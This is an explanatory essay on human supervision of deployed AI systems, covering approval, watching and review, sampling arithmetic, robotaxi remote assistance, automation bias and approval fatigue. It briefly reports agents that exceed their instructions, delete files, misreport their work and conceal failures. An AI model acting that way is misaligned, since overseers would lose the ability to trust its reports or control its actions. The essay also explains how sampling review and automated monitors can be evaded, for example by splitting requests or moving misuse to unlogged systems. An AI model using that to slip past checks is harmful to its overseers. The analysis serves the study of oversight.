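# Direct human supervision of deployed AI systems as a safeguard, in open and classified settings

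## What direct human supervision is and what it has to achieve

Direct human supervision means that people approve, watch or review what a particular deployed AI system does, and have some power to stop or correct it. Radiologists supervise diagnostic software in this way, and programmers supervise coding tools. The European Union's AI Act requires a form of it for high-risk systems. Whether it protects anyone depends on who supervises and what they are guarding against, and both matter most where few people can observe the system.

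In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a defence agency uses an AI system on a secret government network. She gives it several million records that the agency bought from a data broker, showing where phones travelled, which websites their owners read and whom they met. She asks the system to work out which people belong to the same circles. The model's developer has a red line against mass domestic surveillance, meaning a use that it says the model must never serve. One of the developer's employees, who holds a security clearance and works alongside the agency, is responsible for noticing if a use crosses that line.

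The case is invented but based on real concerns. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic wrote that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life. OpenAI, a rival developer, named mass domestic surveillance as a red line in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and offered security-cleared staff "in the loop" among its protections. An update two days later added contract language against deliberately tracking US persons, including through purchased personal information.

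The employee may never see the analyst's request. If he does, the records may not show whose they are, and the same request about people abroad could be ordinary intelligence work. The system may have answered before he becomes suspicious. If he does want to halt the work, he has to stop his own employer's customer.

### Approval, watching and review

Supervision comes in three forms. Under prior approval, the system waits for a person's consent before it acts. For example, a coding agent might ask the user to approve deleting a folder. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions of its own, using software tools.) In live watching, the system acts freely while a person watches and can halt it, as a driver does by keeping a hand near the wheel while the car steers itself. In later review, a person reads all or a sample of the records of what the system did. For example,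 a shop manager might read fifty of last week's several thousand chatbot conversations.

The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg drew much the same division at a seminar in summer 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. According to the summary of her talk in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, approving outputs is "human in the loop", monitoring with the possibility of intervening is "human on the loop", and a person may also examine an output after someone contests it. Monitoring can cover every output or only samples, and can be continuous or happen only when an affected person asks for it.

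Others use these labels more loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply "human in the loop" to any arrangement in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace the phrase to several traditions that have since merged. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise grave actions, and in machine learning to supply responses for further training. A company can therefore say its staff are "in the loop" whether or not they approve anything the system does.

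Real arrangements also mix the forms. One working group at the seminar considered a remote supervisor who looks after a fleet of driverless cars without watching them continuously. The cars escalate critical situations to her but handle time-critical decisions automatically. She can influence only the cases the software escalates, so her value as a safeguard depends heavily on how well it selects them.

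Even after an act is over, a reviewer can change what happens next. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the framework paper that grew out of the seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from two slower kinds. In systemic oversight, a designer might notice over many tasks that a model's performance is drifting, and retrain it. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces regulations or contracts, for instance by ordering retraining based on patient reports.

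### Who supervises, and against what

The supervisor may be the user, someone else on the customer's staff, someone on the developer's staff, or an inspector from outside both organisations. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden currently falls almost entirely on users, because an agent that asks its user for permission makes that user its overseer. Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can hold at once, and give the example of a radiologist who both uses and corrects a diagnostic tool. Their examples of other overseers on the customer's staff are a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who tracks the tool over time. The developer's staff may include forward-deployed engineers, who work with the customer and often on its premises or systems. An outside inspector might be a regulator or an independent auditor.

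The risks they guard against vary just as much. A model can make a mistake, such as missing a bleed in a head scan. It can also act outside its instructions. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that silently edit or delete files, make private data public, or carry out unauthorised financial transactions. An authorised person can also use a model for a forbidden purpose, which is the worry about the analyst. In her case the model may work perfectly, and better performance makes the result worse.

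A radiologist is well placed to catch a bleed that an AI system missed, because she can read the scan herself. But a user who is also the supervisor provides no protection against their own misuse. This double role causes trouble even without bad intent. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a personnel manager who must guard against unfairness in a hiring system and also invite only the best candidates to interview. Her duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper.

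A developer's engineer has nearly the opposite strengths. He knows how the model usually behaves and may recognise that an agent has started doing something odd, but he cannot read a head scan. He also cannot easily tell whether a batch of records is lawful to search, because that depends on purchase contracts and legal authorisations that the customer holds. A lawyer at the analyst's agency could look those up, but she would probably not understand a strange command in an agent's log, and she works for the organisation whose conduct is in doubt. An outside inspector has the least reason to overlook a forbidden use but would arrive far too late to help the patient with the bleed.

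Agents that exceed their instructions can also misreport what they did. Mitchell and colleagues cite agents whose stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and reports that concealed failures. A user who reads only the agent's summary is therefore relying on the agent he is supposed to check.

One deployment may therefore need several supervisors, and Gaube and colleagues expect oversight to spread across people, ranks and organisations. But in their test case, a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility.

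### Technical controls and closed networks

Technical controls are safeguards that work without a person deciding each case. They can replace a human supervisor, but more often they are used alongside one. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they run classifiers, which are separate models that block or flag forbidden inputs or outputs. They also restrict permissions, so that an agent can read the files in a folder but not delete them, and set up automated monitoring. Together, these controls make up the developer's safety stack. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it would run its own safety stack on the Department of War's deployment and keep its classifiers there up to date.

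The line between technical controls and human supervision is slightly blurred. A classifier that blocks a request is a technical control, but one that flags the request for a person to decide is the first stage of human supervision.

In its notice about the 2025 seminar, Schloss Dagstuhl asserts that technical means alone cannot control the risks of AI. This was the seminar's premise, not a finding, but the analyst's case offers a fairly concrete reason to take it seriously. In a memo that The Decoder quotes, Amodei pointed out that a model lacks information about whether the data it is analysing came from US citizens or foreign sources, and whether customers handed it over with consent. A classifier that reads only the same text lacks this information too. A person can at least ask, if he has access to someone who knows.

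A classified network is a government computer network for secret information. To use one, a person needs a clearance, which is the government's formal decision to trust that person with secrets up to a certain level. The person also needs a "need to know", which is a job-related reason to see the particular information. Many classified networks are also air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet or other outside networks. Data therefore cannot flow out over a network connection to, for instance, a developer's monitoring team in another city.

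These arrangements are no longer unusual for commercial AI. Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to bring their technology to the Department of War's classified networks, in environments the department labels Impact Levels 6 and 7. In such a setting, the employee in the opening case may hold the right clearance and sit in the right building but still have no need to know what the analyst is working on.

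### Four conditions

The claim that supervision can serve as a safeguard can be put as a short argument:

1. Supervision is a safeguard against a danger only if it makes that kind of harm less likely or less severe.
2. A supervisor achieves this by intervening in the right cases, so the supervisor must see the activity and judge it correctly.
3. An intervention that comes after the harm does not prevent it, so the supervisor must be able to stop the activity in time.
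4. A person who may not intervene, or who would suffer for it, often will not, so the supervisor must have the authority and independence to act.
5. Where any one of these conditions fails, supervision is not a safeguard against that danger, however well the others hold.

The conditions work in series, and this makes them more demanding than they look. Write $p_{see}$ for the share of harmful acts that the supervisor sees, $p_{judge}$ for the share of those that he judges correctly, $p_{time}$ for the share of those that he could still stop, and $p_{act}$ for the share of those in which he has the standing to go ahead and does. The share of harmful acts that he prevents is then

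$$P = p_{see} \times p_{judge} \times p_{time} \times p_{act}$$

With made-up values of 0.9 throughout, $P$ is about 0.66, so a supervisor who is good at everything still lets through about a third of the harm. If he reads a random one in ten of the records and is flawless otherwise, $P$ is 0.1, and more training in judgement would not raise it.

One objection to the second premise is that supervision also deters. An analyst who expects someone to read her requests may never make the forbidden one, and then nobody has to intervene. Later review is therefore worth more against forbidden use than the formula implies. But deterrence depends on the same conditions. It presumably fades once analysts learn that the reviewer sees almost nothing, or that his complaints have no effect. Nor does it prevent honest errors, such as the software missing the bleed, because fear of being caught has no bearing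 on them.

### The Dagstuhl definition

The Dagstuhl participants approached the problem through hiring, medicine, driving and the AI Act, and reached a similar conclusion. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which restates the first premise above.

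Langer and colleagues list four factors that make a supervisor effective, drawn from the earlier paper by Sterz and colleagues. *Causal power* is the ability to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. A mere observer lacks it, as does someone with a broken stop button or someone whose objections the organisation ignores by default. *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation, including which action would reduce the risk. *Self-control* is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. *Fitting intentions* are those that suit the role, so that the person wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring and intervention down into practical preconditions, which correspond to the four factors roughly as follows.

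| Condition | Factor in Langer and colleagues | Precondition in Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| See the activity | Epistemic access | The information is available, and the supervisor detects it |
| Judge it correctly | Epistemic access; self-control | The supervisor interprets the information correctly |
| Stop it in time | Causal power | An intervention is feasible in the situation |
| Authority and independence | Causal power; fitting intentions | The supervisor has permission, skill and willingness to act |

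The fit is loose in places. For example, self-control has no row of its own. Sterz and colleagues illustrate it with a person whose job of overseeing driverless vehicles is so dull that anyone's mind would wander, and in practice that person fails by not seeing or not judging. The exact number of requirements matters little. In a talk at the seminar, Langer and Sterz combined control and power and listed three requirements.

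Independence is a larger difference. It concerns what happens to a supervisor who acts on his intentions, not whether those intentions are fitting. The developer's employee may sincerely want to enforce the red line and still know that his company could lose the contract if he does. Sterz and colleagues do consider conflicting interests, but as a threat to fitting intentions. When one of the parties pays the supervisor, it seems better to examine the pressure on him directly than to guess at his state of mind.

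Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three factors in their definition are exactly what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. By this reasoning, an organisation that puts someone in charge of an AI system without a working means of stopping it has named a person to blame who is not responsible. Gaube and colleagues consider this illusion of control the most critical way oversight fails.

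Both papers leave open how effective supervision must be. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague, because supervising a factory robot requires different powers from supervising a university admissions tool. The seminar's legal working group added that legal criteria alone cannot set the threshold and that someone has to make a value judgement. The definition also fits some dangers better than others. Langer and colleagues explain risk mitigation as detecting errors, malfunctions and inadequate outputs, which covers the missed bleed and much of what a runaway agent might do. The analyst's request may involve none of these. To catch it, a supervisor has to judge the analyst as well as the machine, and the analyst may help decide what the supervisor can see.

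## How much activity a person can see

A supervisor with access to every record still has limited time to read them. Meeting the first condition therefore depends partly on how many records there are and how long they take to read, so even a conscientious supervisor who makes no mistakes can fail to meet it.

### Approving each request

Prior approval demands the most time from people, because the system stops until someone answers. According to Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic runs an automated monitor that checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. The company would need a great many people to do these checks by hand.

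Suppose that $N$ agents each ask for approval once every $T$ seconds, and that a person takes $d$ seconds to decide. The number of people who must be deciding at any moment is

$$\text{people} = \frac{N \times d}{T}$$

If each of the 30,000 agents makes a request every ten minutes, together they make 50 requests a second. If each decision takes 30 seconds, 1,500 people must be working at any moment, each deciding 120 requests an hour without pause. Staffing those 1,500 positions day and night would take about 6,300 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for breaks or holidays.

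The ten minutes and the 30 seconds are both assumptions, and the answer changes a lot with them. The table gives the number of people deciding at once.

| Time between one agent's requests | 5 seconds a decision | 30 seconds a decision | 5 minutes a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 250 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 31 | 313 |

Ten minutes is probably a generous assumption. Mint also reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. Spread over 30,000 agents running all month, that comes to one decision per agent about every 80 seconds, so a request every ten minutes would cover only one decision in seven or eight. Approving all of them at 30 seconds each would occupy more than 11,000 people around the clock. (This is a rough estimate, since the billion decisions may include agents on other platforms.)

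Figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are consistent with this. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts the median stretch of work without human intervention at about 45 seconds. But the longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. If all 30,000 agents worked for 45 minutes between requests, about 330 people could handle the approvals, but only because each approval would cover far more work.

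Thirty seconds may also be too short. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a careful approver of an agent's actions has to assess each decision point as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done. The evidence includes the agent's written reasoning, the tools it chose, the inputs it gave them and its exchanges with other software modules, and some of this material changes or disappears as the agent runs. Five minutes seems more realistic, and at that rate the 30,000 agents would need 15,000 approvers, or one for every two agents. Approvers could save time by reading less, but their approval would then be a weaker safeguard.

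Prior approval remains practical in the bottom row of the table, where each agent asks only once in eight hours and about 300 people can give every request five minutes. An organisation could therefore require approval only for a few serious kinds of action, such as deleting a database or sending money. However, someone has to list those actions in advance, and the approvers see only the actions on the list.

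### Reading a sample

Later review is cheaper because no agent has to wait and the reviewer decides how much to read. Let $p$ be the share of records that show forbidden activity, and let the reviewer read $k$ records chosen at random. Each record is innocent with probability $1-p$, so all $k$ are innocent with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of seeing at least one forbidden case is whatever remains:

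$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose the staff of the analyst's agency send the system a million requests a month, and a reviewer reads 200 of them.

| Share of requests that are forbidden | Chance of seeing at least one in 200 | Records to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 950,000 |

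Reviewing two hundred records takes perhaps a few days and is usually enough to reveal large-scale misuse. To find one forbidden request in a million records, a reviewer would have to read nearly all of them, which would take one person about eight years at a minute a record.

An 87% chance of seeing at least one forbidden request still leaves almost all of them unread. When 1% of the traffic is forbidden, the month contains 10,000 forbidden requests, and the reviewer reads two of them on average. His chance of reading any particular one is 200 in a million, or 0.02%, the same as for the lone request, so $p_{see}$ in the previous section's formula is the same in both cases. Sampling is valuable against mass misuse because the two requests he finds can lead to an investigation that stops the next 10,000. It is less useful against a rare and grave act, such as one search that identifies a journalist's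 sources, because there may be no further acts to stop.

The reviewer's chance of having seen a forbidden request grows slowly over time. If one request in 10,000 is forbidden, he needs nearly three years of monthly samples to have an even chance of seeing one. If an analyst makes one forbidden request every working day for a year, the chance that the reviewer reads any of them is about 5%, which is a weak deterrent.

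These figures also hold only if the sample is random across all activity and the reviewer recognises a forbidden request when he reads one. Offenders can break the first condition by working where he does not look. If they move nine tenths of the misuse to a system whose logs he never receives, the forbidden share of what he samples falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and his chance of seeing a case drops from 87% to 18%. If they move all of it, his chance is zero however much he reads. This might be hard for outsiders but quite easy for a customer that keeps the logs and decides which projects are open to review.

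The second condition fails when each record looks innocent alone. Suppose the analyst splits her request into ten ordinary-looking questions, and the reviewer needs to see at least two of them together to become suspicious. If he reads 200 random records out of a million, his chance of drawing two or more of the ten is about two in a million. He would do better to choose people at random instead of records. If 5,000 analysts send 200 requests each in a month, reading one analyst's entire month takes the same effort. His chance of picking the right analyst is only 0.02%, but that is about a hundred times higher, and he would see all ten questions.

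### Vehicles per remote assistant

Robotaxi companies already use small teams to help large fleets. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The number on the road per assistant may be lower, because some vehicles are parked or charging. But the 70 include a response team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 people may be free to give ordinary advice.

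Waymo's assistants wait in a common pool, answer a car's request, usually within seconds, and then become available to any other car. They do not watch cars in turn. An assistant who watched 43 cars that way could give each about 84 seconds an hour. Waymo reports more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if all 70 assistants worked without a pause, they could give each ride less than two minutes on average.

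Other companies have similar arrangements. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey sent questions to seven operators of driverless vehicles. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that the truck company's remote specialists give advice when a truck requests it, and that a truck which gets no answer should make a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's reply describes staff who monitor a queue of help requests and connect to a vehicle only when software assigns them to it. Zoox wrote that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a vehicle sends a request. It also tracks how busy they are and will take robotaxis out of service if there are too few staff to support them. That rule is sensible for any form of supervision because it keeps activity within what the available supervisors can support.

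The public still does not know how often the vehicles need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, states that all seven companies refused to disclose this. Waymo told the senator that requests per mile have fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers, but it withheld the numbers as confidential. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but these percentages do not show how many interactions there are.

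Staffing ratios vary widely. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), drawing on a newsletter that follows the companies' earnings calls, reports that the Chinese company WeRide had 40 vehicles per remote operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide still has one operator for every three vehicles. Its competitor Pony.ai has one for every 20. According to commentary published by Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one safety operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed that requirement.

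These ratios will probably keep rising. Waymo plans to expand its fleet five-fold to 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). At February's ratio, Waymo would need about 470 assistants on duty at once, but it expects the cars to need less help per mile, so it may need fewer.

Elektroniktidningen treats the number of vehicles per operator as a measure of how mature the technology is. That is fair if the cars request help less often because they handle more situations well. But the ratio would also rise if the cars requested help less often in situations where they should, and more vehicles per operator means lower costs in both cases. An outsider would need to know how often cars request help and how often they go wrong without requesting it to tell the two cases apart.

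High ratios also work only if vehicles need help at different times. CMC Markets' *BIDU, PONY and WRD* reports that in April 2026 at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped at once in Wuhan with passengers inside. It does not cover Apollo Go's staffing, but at Waymo's ratio of 43 cars to one assistant, if all 43 cars call at once and each call takes a minute, the last car waits more than 40 minutes. Thousands of agents running on the same model could likewise get stuck or go wrong at the same time.

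### Showing people only what matters

Defenders of human supervision can fairly argue that nobody needs to see everything, because a small team can oversee a very large amount of activity if software picks out the cases that matter. Robotaxi companies and Anthropic both work on this principle.

Besides the monitor that checks actions in advance, Anthropic runs a second system that analyses what its agents have already done. According to Mint, this system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. One employee could spend 45 minutes on each of those 50 cases in an ordinary working week. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the system flags one to two transcripts in every 1,000. This implies a weekly total of roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts, of which people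 see about one in every one to two million.

Using software to select transcripts can make human reading far more productive. Suppose that 100 of 100 million transcripts are dangerous, and that the software flags 90 of them along with one in every 1,000 harmless ones, or about 100,000. (These rates are invented.) A person who reads 200 of the flagged transcripts at random has a 16% chance of finding a dangerous one, compared with 0.02% if they choose 200 at random from the full set. If the software also ranks the flagged transcripts well, reading the top-ranked ones first improves the odds further.

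But the other ten dangerous transcripts never reach a reader, and hiring more readers does not change that. $p_{see}$ cannot be higher than the share of harmful cases that the software passes on. With two automated stages, as at Anthropic, the pass rates multiply. If each stage passes on 90% of the harmful cases that reach it, people can see at most 81%. A fixed number of cases for human review also limits $p_{see}$. If a team reads 50 cases a week and there are 500 dangerous ones, it sees at most a tenth of them.

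Software now does much of the monitoring, so someone has to check how well it does it. One way is to sample the transcripts it didn't flag, but the sample has to be large because dangerous transcripts are rare. To be 95% confident that no more than one in 100,000 unflagged transcripts is dangerous, a reviewer would have to read about 300,000 of them and find no dangerous ones. Even then, a week with 50 to 100 million unflagged transcripts could still include 500 to 1,000 dangerous ones. Testers can also plant known bad cases and count how many the software catches. This takes much less work, but it only tests for the kinds of misuse they thought to plant.

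It also matters which software selects the cases a person sees. Anthropic's monitors are separate from the work they check. A robotaxi, by contrast, determines when to call a person for help, and some agents determine when to ask their users for approval. Such systems can refer cases when they are uncertain, but they won't flag the ones they get confidently wrong.

The analyst's request from the opening case would be easy to miss for a related reason. Grouping people by their movements and contacts may be a simple task for the model, so no uncertainty would prompt it to ask anyone. Software that cannot identify whose records they are is also unlikely to select the request as one of the week's 50 cases.

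## Whether a person who is watching notices and judges correctly

A person who receives a case still has to notice what is wrong with it. People often fail to do this even when they have few cases and enough time, so hiring more supervisors does not solve the problem.

### One supervisor watching one car

One night in March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the trip in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

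The employee had completed a three-week training programme, in which operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. She had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times, had no reprimands and had received a performance award. The investigators ruled out fatigue, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening. But her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and the camera inside the car recorded her looking down for nearly a third of it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

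Uber's design relied on the operator's attention. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time. When it determined that a crash was imminent, it delayed braking for a second, partly to let the operator take control. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because of possible radar interference. In simulations, that braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement.

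The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The operator's phone use broke Uber's rules, but the NTSB also described the distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means that people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. Researchers have found the same effect in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation accidents. They have also found that people are less likely to detect a failure when failures are rare, so a more reliable system is harder to supervise.

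Watching takes effort, and on almost every trip it makes no difference. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If a crash like this one happens once in 50,000 runs, an operator who has done 73 runs has had about a 1 in 700 chance of encountering one. Earlier on the same trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. Other operators had similar habits. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule, although supervisors rarely looked at the videos.

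Uber had made the job harder less than five months before the crash by cutting the number of people in each car from two to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). A second person could have spotted the pedestrian and would have discouraged the operator from watching television. Uber later brought back the second operator and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. These changes seem sensible, but a camera can only check where someone is looking, and people also miss errors directly in front of them.

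### Checking work that looks finished

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can affect even someone who is alert and working hard. One cause is that the person sees the machine's answer before forming their own view. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. Another cause is that the output looks complete, so the person sees no sign of where to start doubting it.

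Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each participant used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed an automated check in two, and code with a silent defect in the other two. Code with a silent defect passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functionality and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

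The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They usually didn't realize they had missed one. In 79% of the failures with a valid confidence rating, the participant rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases the participant did more than run the required check, but often the extra checks could not have exposed the defect, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task the agent's billing code ignored refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero, but first they had to think of refunds. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not realise what it meant. More effort of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because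 the main difficulty was knowing what to test.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, but even the advanced group left more than two in five unfixed. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

It is hard to say whether people would do better or worse in real work. The tasks had no real consequences, and one participant said they would check more carefully if the stakes were high. But the agent made an error in four of the six tasks, which should have made participants suspicious. The defects also varied widely in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of those in the billing task and 8% of those in another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

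### Approving by habit

Prior approval requires many small judgements, and nearly all of them have the same answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to fast, automatic thinking, which routine decisions encourage. People do not easily switch to slow, deliberate thinking in the middle of a task, so they are likely to approve a dangerous request that follows fifty harmless ones just as quickly.

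Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone is little evidence of how well users judge the requests, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of them. A more informative test is to plant a dangerous request and count how many people refuse it.

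Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

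Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in human approvers doing badly. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, where deleting a database would have had no consequences for them. Some of the decline within sessions may reflect differences between testers, since people who approve everything quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the rate could be well above 13.6% and still be low. If $p_{judge}$ is 0.136 and the other three terms in the earlier formula stay at 0.9, the supervisor prevents about 10% of the harm, compared with 66% when all four are 0.9.

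By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off.

People without a software background also approve things they did not ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action individually. Others first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

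People who wrote the rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who had to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was already at work, and they tended to agree when it asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under this system, a person had approved 133. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since a user can decide that an unrequested action is useful. But a safeguard against agents that exceed their instructions does not achieve much if users usually approve the extra actions.

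The three studies found very different success rates, and the differences are informative.

| Study | What people checked | How common the problem was | Share of problems caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of each action | Everyday actions in plain language | 7 of 18 actions | About 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Short programs | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks, visible failures in 2 more | 39% |
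| Anthropic | Commands in a coding session | 1 per session | 13.6% |

(The 60% is an estimate. The 140 rules imply 35 rule-writers, who together faced 245 unrequested actions and blocked about 40% of them, and the people who approved each action did about 20 points better.)

People caught fewer problems where problems were rarer, as research on complacency would predict, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause. Still, dangerous actions are presumably much rarer in most real deployments than in any of these studies, so people there could catch even less than 13.6% of them.

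### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these failures get worse over time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Reliable supervision takes attention, critical judgement, skill in the underlying task and an understanding of what the system is currently doing. People maintain these abilities largely by doing the task themselves, so when an agent does it instead, they practise less and understand less of what is going on. A more capable agent therefore leaves its supervisor less prepared when it fails. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation.

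They cite research on people who lose skills after long use of automation, early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, and experienced developers who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but much of it concerns the use of AI in general. It does not measure whether supervisors catch fewer errors over a period of months.

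If using agents weakened people's judgement, frequent users should have missed more of the silent defects, but Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between experience with agents and success. This counts slightly against both the claim that supervising agents weakens people's judgement and the common reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. With only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

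Mitchell and colleagues reject the comparison with search engines for a different reason. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a multi-step plan. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, since an explanation can be wrong and can anchor the reader's judgement.

Their argument about training is more speculative. Developers train many models on human feedback. If a tired supervisor approves whatever sounds confident, and the developer treats the approval as a sign of good work, the next model may become better at sounding confident. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Developers could reduce this risk by comparing approvals with an independent measure of whether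 the approved actions were correct.

### When checking costs as much as doing

So far, the failures have been ones that a more careful person might avoid. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make a stronger claim. They write about British policing, where general-purpose models can draft reports, summarise intelligence and sort incoming cases. In their view, human review of many such tasks is incoherent even if the reviewer is excellent. Their preprint, which has not yet gone through peer review, gives an argument with roughly these steps:

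1. A narrow AI tool, such as one that estimates the risk of reoffending, returns a score. The human reviewer adds context that the tool lacks and decides whether the score makes sense, without redoing the tool's work.
2. A general-purpose model writes the analysis that the person would otherwise have written.
3. To find an error in an analysis, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently.
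4. If the reviewer already knows it, the tool has contributed nothing.
5. If the reviewer works it out, they have redone the work that the organisation wanted to save.
6. An organisation therefore cannot have both the full time savings and meaningful human review.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. If a person needs $d$ hours to do a task and $c$ hours to check the machine's version properly, the tool can save at most $1 - c/d$ of the time. Relins and Birks in effect claim that $c$ is close to $d$, but whether this is true depends on the task.

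It is clearly false for some mathematics. A proof can take months to find, but if the author writes it in a formal language, software can check every step quickly. The reviewer then only needs to confirm that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means, so $c$ is tiny compared with $d$, and the reviewer need not be able to find the proof.

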